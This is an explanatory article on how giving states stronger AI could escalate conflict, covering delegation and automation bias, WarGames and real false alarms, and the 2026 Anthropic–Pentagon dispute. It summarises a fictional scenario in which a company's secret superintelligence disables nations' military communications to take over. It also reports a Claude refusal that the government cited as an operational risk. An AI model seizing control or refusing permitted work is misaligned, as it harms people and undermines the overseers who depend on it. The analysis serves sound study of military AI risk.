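# How giving armed forces or governments stronger AI could escalate conflict

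## How could giving a state a stronger AI escalate a conflict?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for planning, supply, sifting intelligence, cyber defence, missile warning and steering vehicles, according to a chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke on military AI and global catastrophe. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2025) reports that all nine states with nuclear weapons are investing in military AI. A government with a stronger AI than its rivals might let it make more and more decisions, and a dispute that people might have contained could then grow into a larger conflict.

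The AI in this scenario does roughly what its holder wants. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Samuel Martin, 2024) therefore classifies the scenario as misuse, where human decisions are the main cause of the disaster, and distinguishes it from the better-known fear of an AI that turns on its makers.

### The chain

The scenario has three steps: transfer, delegation and escalation. Transfer means an armed force, government or faction gets a stronger AI through sale, development, gift or theft. Delegation means letting an AI system, by formal order or by habit, make or carry out decisions that people made before. Escalation means the conflict becomes more intense or wider in scope.

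Two hypothetical states, A and B, lie on opposite shores of a strait. Both claim the right to police it, both keep warships there, and each has missiles that can reach the other's ports. A then obtains an AI that analyzes radar, satellite and radio data faster and better than anything B has. Nothing else has changed yet.

A needs both a motive to delegate to its AI and an organisation that can manage the delegation. The motive may be ambition, or fear that B will soon do the same (scholars dispute whether such competition amounts to an arms race). Maas and colleagues point out that every military technology faces operational, organisational and cultural barriers, and that armed forces which buy AI from private firms also have to deal with mismatched procedures and requirements. Early accidents can reduce enthusiasm too. A may therefore end up using its new system only for routine work such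 as scheduling ship repairs. What Maas and colleagues say about how armed forces buy and absorb equipment will probably stay relevant longer than their points about the brittleness of new technology, which date quickly.

For delegation to lead to escalation, the AI must also choose more force than A's officers would have, or act so fast that nobody can reverse its choice. B must also notice the action and mind it. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, counts an increase in violence as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. The study treats it as nearly axiomatic that people, rather than weapons, escalate conflicts. Delegation makes that harder to maintain, and RAND already qualifies it by adding that technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets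 it cross thresholds sooner.

Some arithmetic helps to see how the steps combine. Let *t* be the chance that A gets the stronger AI, and *d* the chance that A, once it has the AI, delegates decisions in the strait to it. Let *e₁* be the chance of escalation with delegation and *e₀* the chance without. The chain then adds this much to the risk:

*t* × *d* × (*e₁* − *e₀*)

With made-up values of 0.5 for *t*, 0.4 for *d*, 0.10 for *e₁* and 0.04 for *e₀*, the result is 0.012, so the AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the dispute's existing 4 per cent risk of escalation. If the AI is calmer or more accurate than A's officers, *e₁* falls below *e₀* and the transfer makes escalation less likely. Whether the transfer raises or lowers the risk is therefore an open question. The formula also leaves out the possibility that B is alarmed by the transfer alone and acts before A has delegated anything.

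### How a dispute grows

SIPRI and *Dangerous Thresholds* both classify escalation by intention. Escalation is deliberate when someone intends it, as when state A sinks a patrol boat to drive state B out of a strait. It is inadvertent when someone acts intentionally without realising that the act crosses a line. For example, A flies unarmed drones over a small island that B regards as home soil, and B treats the flight as an attack. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act itself, as when a software fault sends one of A's missiles into B's harbour.

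*Dangerous Thresholds* describes a real case of inadvertent escalation. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not seen cruise missiles used in that conflict before, and they took their use as a major escalation. An AI that picks weapons for efficiency would apply the same criterion that misled NATO's planners. Better intelligence would only partly help, because governments often do not know how they will react to an event until it occurs, according to RAND, and an AI cannot learn a threshold from training data before that threshold has formed.

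AI makes it harder to classify escalation as deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Suppose state A authorises its system to fire on any armed boat that comes within a mile, and the system correctly does so. A's government intended the rule but may never have imagined that particular shot. The workable approach is to classify a shot by the intentions of the people who authorised the system. A shot that follows their rule is deliberate or inadvertent, while a shot at a fishing boat that the system mistook for an armed one is accidental.

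An essay from the MIT Center for International Studies argues that truly inadvertent wars, which break out without policymakers' authorisation, are rare. This is a serious objection to the claim that one stray shot could start a war by itself, but a weaker objection to the claim that an AI could contribute to war by shaping what policymakers believe when they authorise force. The historical record is also little guide to what would happen if a state delegated some of that authority to an AI, because it comes from a world where people held the authority.

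The danger of war can grow even when neither side wants one. One reason is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and both end up worse off. For example, state A might put its AI in charge of coastal defence. State B finds that A can now track B's whole fleet, so it moves missiles closer to the shore, which leaves A in more danger than before. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes the concept from the political scientist Robert Jervis. He lists it among the main causes of inadvertent escalation, along with the confusion of war and a preference for offensive doctrine, and he expects AI to make matters worse by leaving less time to de-escalate.

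Crisis stability is high when neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first. If one state's AI can find all of its rival's launchers, the rival has reason to fire them before it loses them, so stability is low. SIPRI uses a similar term, strategic stability, for a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to launch a first nuclear strike.

### When advice becomes delegation

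An AI can advise, carry out orders or decide. A's system advises when it recommends that a frigate block a channel and the captain makes the choice. It carries out an order when the captain picks a target and a drone finds its own way there. It decides when it picks the target and fires.

Another set of terms describes what the person can still do. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when A's captain presses a button before every shot. With a human on the loop, a person can only watch and veto, as when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless the captain stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody has a part in the decision, as when an underwater drone beyond radio contact attacks a submarine. Much of this is old, and Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries have for years defended their ships with last-ditch anti-missile guns that can work fully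 autonomously.

Governments often promise that a human will stay in control. Just over half of the states with nuclear weapons have said so explicitly about nuclear use, by SIPRI's count. States generally agree on the principle, but they have no consensus on how to define human control or put it into practice, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

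The definition matters partly because people can get into the habit of approving whatever an AI recommends. Suppose State A's AI sends a duty officer 200 recommendations a week on which vessels to intercept, and two of them are wrong. At first the officer checks every one and catches both errors. After some months in which the AI is right 99 times in 100, the officer checks fewer, and eventually approves them all without checking. A's ships then go where they would go if the AI controlled the fleet directly, errors included, although nobody ordered the delegation and A's rules still require a human in the loop.

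Several pressures push the officer that way. SIPRI names automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence or judgement, and the loss of skill among operators who seldom do the work themselves. It also warns that opaque recommendations can make a decision-maker more likely to act. Speed leaves no time for doubts to surface. Martin describes the resulting human control as "de jure, not de facto".

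The officer's perfect acceptance rate that week does not prove delegation, because the AI may have been right every time. The test is whether the officer would refuse a bad recommendation, which A could check by planting some and counting the refusals. Martin concedes that it is hard to imagine nobody consulting a head of state before a nuclear launch. Delegation by habit is easier to imagine at lower levels, in warnings, interceptions and target lists. But those lower-level decisions help shape the head of state's understanding of events, and so the decision to launch.

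### Who might start it

Of the states that might start an escalation, the easiest to sympathize with is one that fears falling behind. It might prefer that neither side delegate anything to AI, but delegate anyway because it expects its rival to. A mistaken fear can have the same effect. Martin argues that leaders who see a rival racing towards powerful AI may assume, even falsely, that a decisive lead brings rapid military dominance, and may risk war to avoid being dominated.

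An aggressor wants the strait with or without AI, and a stronger AI makes it look easy to seize. Martin is sceptical of the most extreme case, where one state conquers the world, because wars of conquest are rare and the conqueror would need a military lead equivalent to a century or more. Seizing a strait requires a much smaller lead, so his doubts only partly apply.

A general, a party faction or a company could use the AI to seize power from its own government. In Martin's story, a company called AlphaBrain secretly builds a superintelligent AI, disables the military communications of countries that resist, and effectively becomes a world government. In the strait scenario, a takeover like this is dangerous because B may no longer know who commands A's missiles.

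An intruder from outside both governments can steal a state's AI, tamper with it or feed it false information. SIPRI notes that systems that learn from data are especially vulnerable to attacks that could cause critical errors in judging threats. Johnson's Modern War Institute essay describes a scenario in which a third party spreads false reports of missile launches during a crisis between nuclear rivals. His closest real example is from India in 2019, when a disinformation campaign followed a terrorist attack in Jammu and Kashmir, tempers rose during an election, and India retaliated against Pakistan. This is weak evidence for the power of disinformation, because India might well have retaliated for the attack alone.

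The differences matter because a response that works with one actor can be useless or harmful with another. Reassurance may calm a frightened state but encourage an aggressor, and neither reassurance nor threats can be directed at an intruder nobody can identify.

### How the scenario entered writing on AI risk

Strategists have studied escalation since the early Cold War, but researchers on global catastrophe were late to study military AI. Maas and colleagues found that, with a few exceptions, these researchers had paid it relatively little attention and had concentrated on future, far more capable systems from outside the defence sector.

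In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues surveyed prominent researchers on AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and divide the probability among possible causes. The survey listed five scenarios: a hostile superintelligence, two slower ways of losing control to AI systems, war that AI makes worse, and intentional misuse outside such a war. The median for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other scenarios" received 20. The figures measure each scenario's share of an assumed catastrophe, not how likely an AI-driven war is. Respondents disagreed widely, and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

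Martin turned the survey's scenarios, and the free-text comments about "other" ones, into stories with scores out of ten. Two are about war. In "The 60 Second War", the United States and China race for advanced AI and for control of Taiwan, and a Chinese invasion grows into an exchange of drone swarms, bioweapons and nuclear arms. It scores 4 for plausibility and 9 for severity. In "Catalytic Conflict", a Russian monitoring system mistakes an exercise for a real drone attack, and NATO panics and strikes first. It scores 5 for plausibility and 7 for severity. The story is about how accidents spread, but it has a sizeable gap because it never explains how a false alarm inside a Russian system causes NATO to panic.

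Martin writes that the scores are based on "initial intuition and judgement" and are meant to identify scenarios that deserve more research. They also assume a world ten to twenty years ahead in which AI is powerful, widespread and mostly obedient, so a 5 for plausibility does not mean a 50 per cent chance. He still ranks war as the largest of the misuse threats, because past wars give a precedent and the routes from specific technologies to destruction are easier to trace than the routes to, say, a worldwide tyranny.

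His own path to catastrophe has five steps: the AI becomes capable enough, someone builds and deploys the weapon, a war starts, it escalates to total war, and civilisation ends. Delegating decisions to AI is not one of these steps, but it does appear in the stories. In "The 60 Second War", people start the war on purpose but then cannot recall their forces, because they have already handed so much to AI decision-makers.

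## What does the film WarGames get right and wrong?

In John Badham's thriller *WarGames*, released in the United States on 3 June 1983, a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it cannot distinguish a game from an attack. Several scenes closely resemble real events at warning centres between 1979 and 1983. The film is much weaker on rivalry between states.

### The plot as a series of decisions

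In *WarGames*, the US Air Force runs a surprise drill on its missile crews, and many officers refuse to turn the keys that launch the missiles. John McKittrick, an engineer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks, concludes that people are the unreliable part of the system. Officials replace the officers with a computer, WOPR, which constantly simulates wars and learns from the results.

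David Lightman, a teenager looking for new computer games, dials into WOPR, guesses a password and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, playing as the Soviet Union. NORAD's officers briefly mistake the simulated missiles for real ones. They discover the error, but WOPR keeps playing and fills their screens with simulated Soviet bombers and submarines, and the officers prepare to retaliate. Stephen Falken, the AI researcher who created WOPR, persuades them to wait for reports from the bases that appear to be under attack. The bases are unharmed, and the officers do not retaliate.

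WOPR then starts guessing the launch codes. Switching it off would not help, because the missiles would launch if the computer went dead. Falken and David get it to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game ends in a draw. WOPR runs through its plans for nuclear war, finds that none has a winner, and gives up control of the missiles.

### Replacing the officers

McKittrick's reasoning has some merit. A threat to retaliate works only if somebody will carry it out, so a government that relies on the threat has reason to worry when many crews refuse in a drill. But he treats refusal only as a defect, when it can also stop a leader from misusing the weapons.

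American officials who dealt with real failures of the warning system concluded, unlike McKittrick in the film, that people should stay in control. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in July 1980 that the country had to keep trusting the "human element", according to papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the failures, wrote in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that trained people judge the data at every step and that only they can order a response. The Soviet Union later came closer to WOPR with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if its leaders were dead or out of reach.

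The general in the film who distrusts the computer is based on James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD and favoured keeping people involved in the decision. Hartinger was too confident in his own equipment. In March 1980 he wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the previous November's false alarm, but NORAD's computers had produced three more false alarms by 6 June.

### A simulation on the live screens

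The mistake at the centre of WarGames, a simulated attack taken for a real one, also happened in real life. On 9 November 1979 NORAD was using its live warning computers to test software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulated attack appeared on the regular displays at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

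Newspapers reported that someone had caused the false alarm by loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive considers that a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test data had entered the live system, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test site outside its mountain headquarters, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress. The film's computer, WOPR, has the same design flaw, because it both plays the war games and runs the missiles.

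A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip failed and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At 2:26 in the morning, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because they had no display of the messages they were sending. Three days later, they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and set off the alarm again.

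Within minutes of the first warning, every command post had decided that the data was wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. All three checks depend on the false data being inconsistent or implausible, as it is when a broken chip produces it. WOPR produces a consistent, plausible attack, so on this point the film is a better warning about capable AI than the real incidents are.

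Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO thought the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both can be right, since a crisis is far short of a war. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had sent Carter a secret complaint about the November alarm, and Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried about American complacency. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political confrontation. That seems right, so the calm outcomes of 1979 and 1980 are limited evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

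The best-known story about these alarms is also the least certain. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that a call at three in the morning warned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, of 2,200 incoming missiles, and that Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when the all-clear came. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The supposed caller, William Odom, certainly received a false alarm himself. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon told him on 3 October 1979 that a missile had been launched off Oregon.

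### How likely is an alarm to be real?

The officers who doubted their screens had arithmetic on their side. Divide time into short windows, in each of which the system either raises an alarm or stays quiet. Suppose that the chance of a real attack in a window is 1 in 10,000, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the windows without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

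(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. It is easier to see with whole numbers. A million windows contain 100 attacks, of which the system catches 99. The other 999,900 windows produce about 1,000 false alarms. So 99 alarms out of roughly 1,100 are real, and a machine that fired at every alarm would be wrong ten times out of eleven, despite equipment that sounds excellent.

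These inputs are made up, but the real system did produce many harmless alarms. By Hart and Goldwater's count, from January 1979 to the end of June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or adjustments, and 147 about possible threats to North America, or almost two a week. Four went up to a threat assessment, which brings in senior officers, and none reached the final stage, which brings in the president. Nobody can work out the 1 in 10,000 from these figures, because the record contains no nuclear attacks, so that number is always a judgement about politics.

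If an officer in a severe crisis instead puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100, the officer should conclude that the same alarm from the same equipment is about 91 per cent likely to be real. If fear has made that estimate too high, an officer who reasons perfectly will still believe a false alarm, and so will a computer given the same estimate.

A second sensor helps show whether an alarm is real. The United States checked its satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, against radars, which track the missile itself. If a radar with the same error rates also reports an attack, the chance that the 9 per cent alarm is real rises to 99 per cent. If the radar detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. This works only if the two sensors err independently. In June 1980 SAC could compare NORAD's messages with a direct feed from some of the sensors. An AI that merges every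 feed into a single assessment could remove that protection, even if it were more accurate than any one sensor.

Disbelieving alarms is also risky. A June 1980 memo in the National Security Archive, apparently by Brown, expresses falling confidence in the computers, but also a determination that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, less than four months after the film opened, the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Tension was already high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before, the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was false and, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), recorded it as a system malfunction.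 The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports.

According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false was that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing. An engineer could have written all of this into a computer program. But Petrov also told interviewers that he had acted on a gut feeling and did not want to cause a third world war. Those motives are closer to those of the officers who would not turn their keys. It is impossible to say how much of his decision was inference and how much was reluctance, so his case doesn't clearly support the claim that a well-designed AI would have done the same.

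Petrov's story is often exaggerated. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) says he alone prevented a Soviet launch. But Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on an interview he gave to the journalist David Hoffman, says an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. An account held by the National Security Archive says he decided not to notify his superiors. Both accounts can be true if the general staff received the automatic alert but not his endorsement of it. His judgement clearly mattered, but nobody knows what the general staff would have done if he had endorsed the warning. The Soviet authorities first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork, which would not have encouraged other officers to question a computer's warning.

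### RYAN and Able Archer

The nearest Soviet counterpart to WOPR's predictions of war was Project RYAN, named after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The KGB and its allied services began it in the early 1980s to detect preparations for a Western surprise attack. A computer would weigh many small signs together, including unusually full car parks at government offices, more missile maintenance, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

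According to one widely believed account, RYAN helped bring the world close to war in November 1983. From 7 to 11 November, NATO ran Able Archer 83, a command exercise in which staffs rehearsed the move from a conventional war in Europe to nuclear strikes. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, later claimed that Moscow feared the exercise concealed a real first strike. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board described a cycle in which anxious leaders asked for more reports through RYAN, and the reports made them more anxious.

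The historian Simon Miles rejects this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Using archives from the Soviet Union's former allies, he found that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers were arguing over which warning signs to include, and settled on a final list of 292 only in 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered it a waste of time. Miles found no evidence that Soviet-bloc leaders believed Able Archer was a disguised attack or considered striking first. Similar exercises took place every year. Russian memoirs of the period describe the shooting down of the airliner as the dangerous moment and do not mention Able Archer.

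The best evidence on the other side is that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany, loaded with nuclear bombs, went on 24-hour alert during the exercise, according to US intelligence records cited by Jones and Hoffman in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. The alert makes complete calm unlikely, but it could have been a precaution, since a government can prepare to retaliate without believing that an attack is coming. Miles's case is very strong on RYAN but less strong on what the top leaders thought, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed. The most defensible reading is that Soviet forces were nervous and that no computer was close to starting a war.

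That week, Leonard Perroots, an intelligence chief with US Air Forces in Europe, saw Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert and advised against raising American readiness to match. He later became convinced that war had been close. His advice deserves more attention than RYAN gets, because a system programmed to match the other side's readiness would have left both sides on higher alert.

### The missing rival

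WOPR has no Soviet counterpart in the film. In 1980, before the film was made, journalists asked Pentagon officials about the Soviet side, and whether duty officers there might detect an American alert caused by a false alarm and start a "chain reaction". An official would not rule it out, and hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Suppose states A and B each have an AI that watches the other's forces. A false alarm leads A's AI to order missile crews to their posts. B's AI detects this and does the same. A's AI now has real evidence of B's preparations, and every sensor confirms it. Waiting for damage reports, as Falken advises, would expose the original error, but B's missiles would still be ready to fire, and B would have had a real reason to ready them.

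The film also leaves out competition as a motive for automating. McKittrick automates because his own officers hesitated. A government with that motive can put the officers back once the machine fails, but one that automates because it fears its rival's machine will be tempted to keep its own even after a near-disaster. The real Soviet leadership was closer to the second case. Its analysts were warning that the United States might soon gain military superiority, and RYAN was partly a high-technology response to that worry.

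Nobody in the film wants a war. David wants to play a game, the generals want to defend the country, and WOPR has no grievance against anyone. Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, saw a similar danger. On 2 June 1983, the day before the film opened, he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil. This is a reasonable view of the Cold War in 1983, but it leaves out an aggressor who knows the alarm is false and sees it as an excuse to attack, or who orders WOPR to win a war.

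### Could a machine learn restraint by playing itself?

The film's ending depends on an analogy between nuclear war and tic-tac-toe, a game in which both players see the whole board, one wins exactly when the other loses, and careful play always ends in a draw. In a nuclear crisis, each side hides its forces, both can lose, and someone has to decide what counts as winning before a machine can learn from playing.

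WOPR stops because none of its war plans has a winner. It never learns that the missiles are real or that killing people is bad. If its programmers had scored a war as a win for whichever side lost fewer cities, some of the plans would have had winners, and the same learning process would have led it to launch.

The film's lesson also depends on the weapons. Suppose a state loses 100 points if it is hit by a full nuclear strike and loses nothing if there is peace. If both sides can always retaliate, a state that strikes first also loses 100, so striking first is never better than waiting. Now suppose a better AI finds most of the rival's launchers, so that a state that strikes first loses only 20. A state that waits still loses 100 if its rival strikes, so waiting is better only if the chance of that is below 20 per cent. A machine that played this second game against itself could learn either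 to wait or to strike first, depending on what it came to expect its opponent to do. Crises are less stable in the second game, even though the machine is as good at learning as before.

Even within the story, the rescue is lucky. WOPR had been simulating wars continuously without learning that they were futile, until Falken and David gave it a simpler game moments before it would have launched. Experiments that put today's language models in charge of simulated states test machine restraint better than the film does.

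The earlier rescue, when the officers wait for the bases to report, is more believable. Real governments may not be able to wait. Land-based Soviet missiles needed about 30 minutes to arrive and submarine missiles could need less, and in Gates's account Brzezinski thought the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that when American planners adopted an option in the late 1970s to launch while under attack, they weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

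### The film in Washington

Ronald Reagan, a family friend of the film's co-writer Lawrence Lasker, watched *WarGames* and discussed its plot with members of Congress, his advisers and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His interest in the film probably helped bring about National Security Decision Directive 145, the first presidential directive on computer security, which he issued in 1984. News coverage of a possible "WarGames scenario" also contributed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The sequence of events makes some influence likely, but both measures might have come without the film. The risk of intrusion was real. While the film was in development, Willis Ware, a security expert at RAND, told the writers that even a secure military computer might have a remote connection so that people could work at weekends.

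There is less evidence that *WarGames* changed Reagan's mind about nuclear war. As Miles notes, the film that "greatly depressed" Reagan, according to his diary, was *The Day After*, a television drama about the destruction of a Kansas town. The policies that followed *WarGames* aimed to keep people like David out of computers, and did not settle how much authority a computer like WOPR should have.

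## Who supplies armed forces with AI, and how much may it decide today?

The US armed forces get much of their most capable AI from companies that also sell it to the public. They often acquire it through an ordinary purchase, and the seller's terms can limit what they delegate to it. In 2026, a dispute over such terms between the Pentagon and one supplier, Anthropic, reached the federal courts and was still unresolved in late November.

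### The suppliers

In June 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it was the first company to put frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) on the US government's classified networks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic was one of four American companies that signed contracts with the Department of Defense in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies in its classified systems. The eight included xAI and Google but not Anthropic. OpenAI also made a deal with the Pentagon, and some ChatGPT users reportedly uninstalled the app in response.

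These contracts are small for the companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, so a $200 million contract would be less than half a per cent of that, even if the Pentagon spent it all in one year. The Pentagon has more leverage through its other contractors, because it can forbid them to use a supplier's products in their work for the Pentagon.

Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the Maven Smart System, the best-known American targeting software, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025, Arab News reports. Some groups get AI without any agreement with the company that makes it. Anthropic found that a cell in northern Yemen had tried to use its AI model, Claude, to design guided rockets and missiles, including one with a claimed range of 2,000 km. Anthropic banned the accounts and saw no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon.

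### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it did not consider current models reliable enough, and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of fundamental rights. Talks between the two collapsed in February 2026.

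Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes Anthropic's limits more broadly than the company does. He told CNBC that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Terms that broad would exclude much of what an armed force does. Under Anthropic's own description, officers could still use Claude for intelligence and planning, both of which had reportedly been among its uses.

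On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged each designation in a different court.

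Courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the one made under Title 10, the body of law on the armed forces. She ruled that the department had violated the company's constitutional rights and had wanted to make a public example of it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on supply chains.

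The two courts applied different laws and did not disagree about Anthropic's motives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Title 10 law requires a bad motive, while the appeals court read the 2018 law as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The government argued that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

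That is a legitimate military concern, whatever the reasons for Anthropic's limits, because a commander who plans around a system needs to know that it will work, and a supplier's veto makes this less certain. But the evidence of danger was fairly weak. Anthropic had fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges relied partly on the theoretical possibility that Anthropic could send an altered update. They did not have to decide whether current models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which was the original disagreement.

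The Pentagon also kept using Claude, the product it called a risk. CNBC reported that Claude supported US operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Al Jazeera reported, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The use in Iran weakens the claim that Claude was an urgent danger, though an armed force may need months to replace a tool it distrusts.

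On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse expects the court to agree (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

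If vendors must accept any lawful use, they can no longer use contracts to limit what the military lets AI decide. Only the law and the Pentagon's own policies would still limit it, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policies.

### Who decides, by function

How much AI may decide varies a good deal from one military function to another.

| Function | Authority, according to governments and armed forces | What other evidence adds |
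|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | AI sorts data, and commanders act on the results | Reporting places Maven and Claude in US use, and AI video analysis in Ukraine |
| Target selection | People approve the targets | Reports describe cursory checks in Gaza; the US has not disclosed whether AI had a role at Minab |
| Weapons that choose targets | The US requires "appropriate" human judgement, but not approval of every shot | Drones cause most Russian casualties in Ukraine, but people fly many of them remotely |
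| Cyber operations | The main US directive on autonomous weapons does not apply | US agencies reportedly use Claude, with unknown authority |
| Nuclear warning | In the US, human operators interpret the data | Companies and the Pentagon are developing AI to filter and combine warnings |
| Nuclear use | Seven of nine nuclear-armed states promise human control | The states have no common definition and no way to check |

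### From analysis to targets

The US military has run AI programmes for war since at least 2017. One of them, Maven, combines battlefield data, identifies possible targets and speeds up decisions. For example, a drone might film a truck near a warehouse, a satellite might photograph the same truck at a launch site, and an antenna might detect a radio signal there. An analyst might need a day to connect these three observations. Software like Maven could put them on one map within seconds and mark the warehouse as a possible missile store, which is already a judgement about what the evidence means.

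Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran in 2026, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", without naming them. He said the tools had cut processes that took hours or days down to seconds. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot.

Both statements can be true, because a person can make the final decision in two seconds or two hours. Outsiders would learn more from how long officers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

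On 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arab News reports at least 168 dead, most of them children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

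The public evidence doesn't support that yet. The US has not disclosed whether AI was involved, and an officer with an outdated map could make the same mistake without AI. If AI proposed the school as a target and Cooper's assurance is correct, a person approved it. That would suggest that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard.

More is public about Israel's systems in Gaza, mostly through journalists. Arab News names four machine-learning systems, Lavender, Habsora ("the Gospel"), Where's Daddy and Fire Factory, that reportedly did much of the target-finding and strike planning. They search surveillance feeds, communications data and databases, then propose targets, munitions and schedules. Before the military had such software, its analysts reportedly found around 50 targets in a whole year, but with it they could reach 100 in a single day. The Israeli military says such systems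 are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. The Israeli outlet +972 reported that Lavender produced vast lists of targets that people checked only cursorily.

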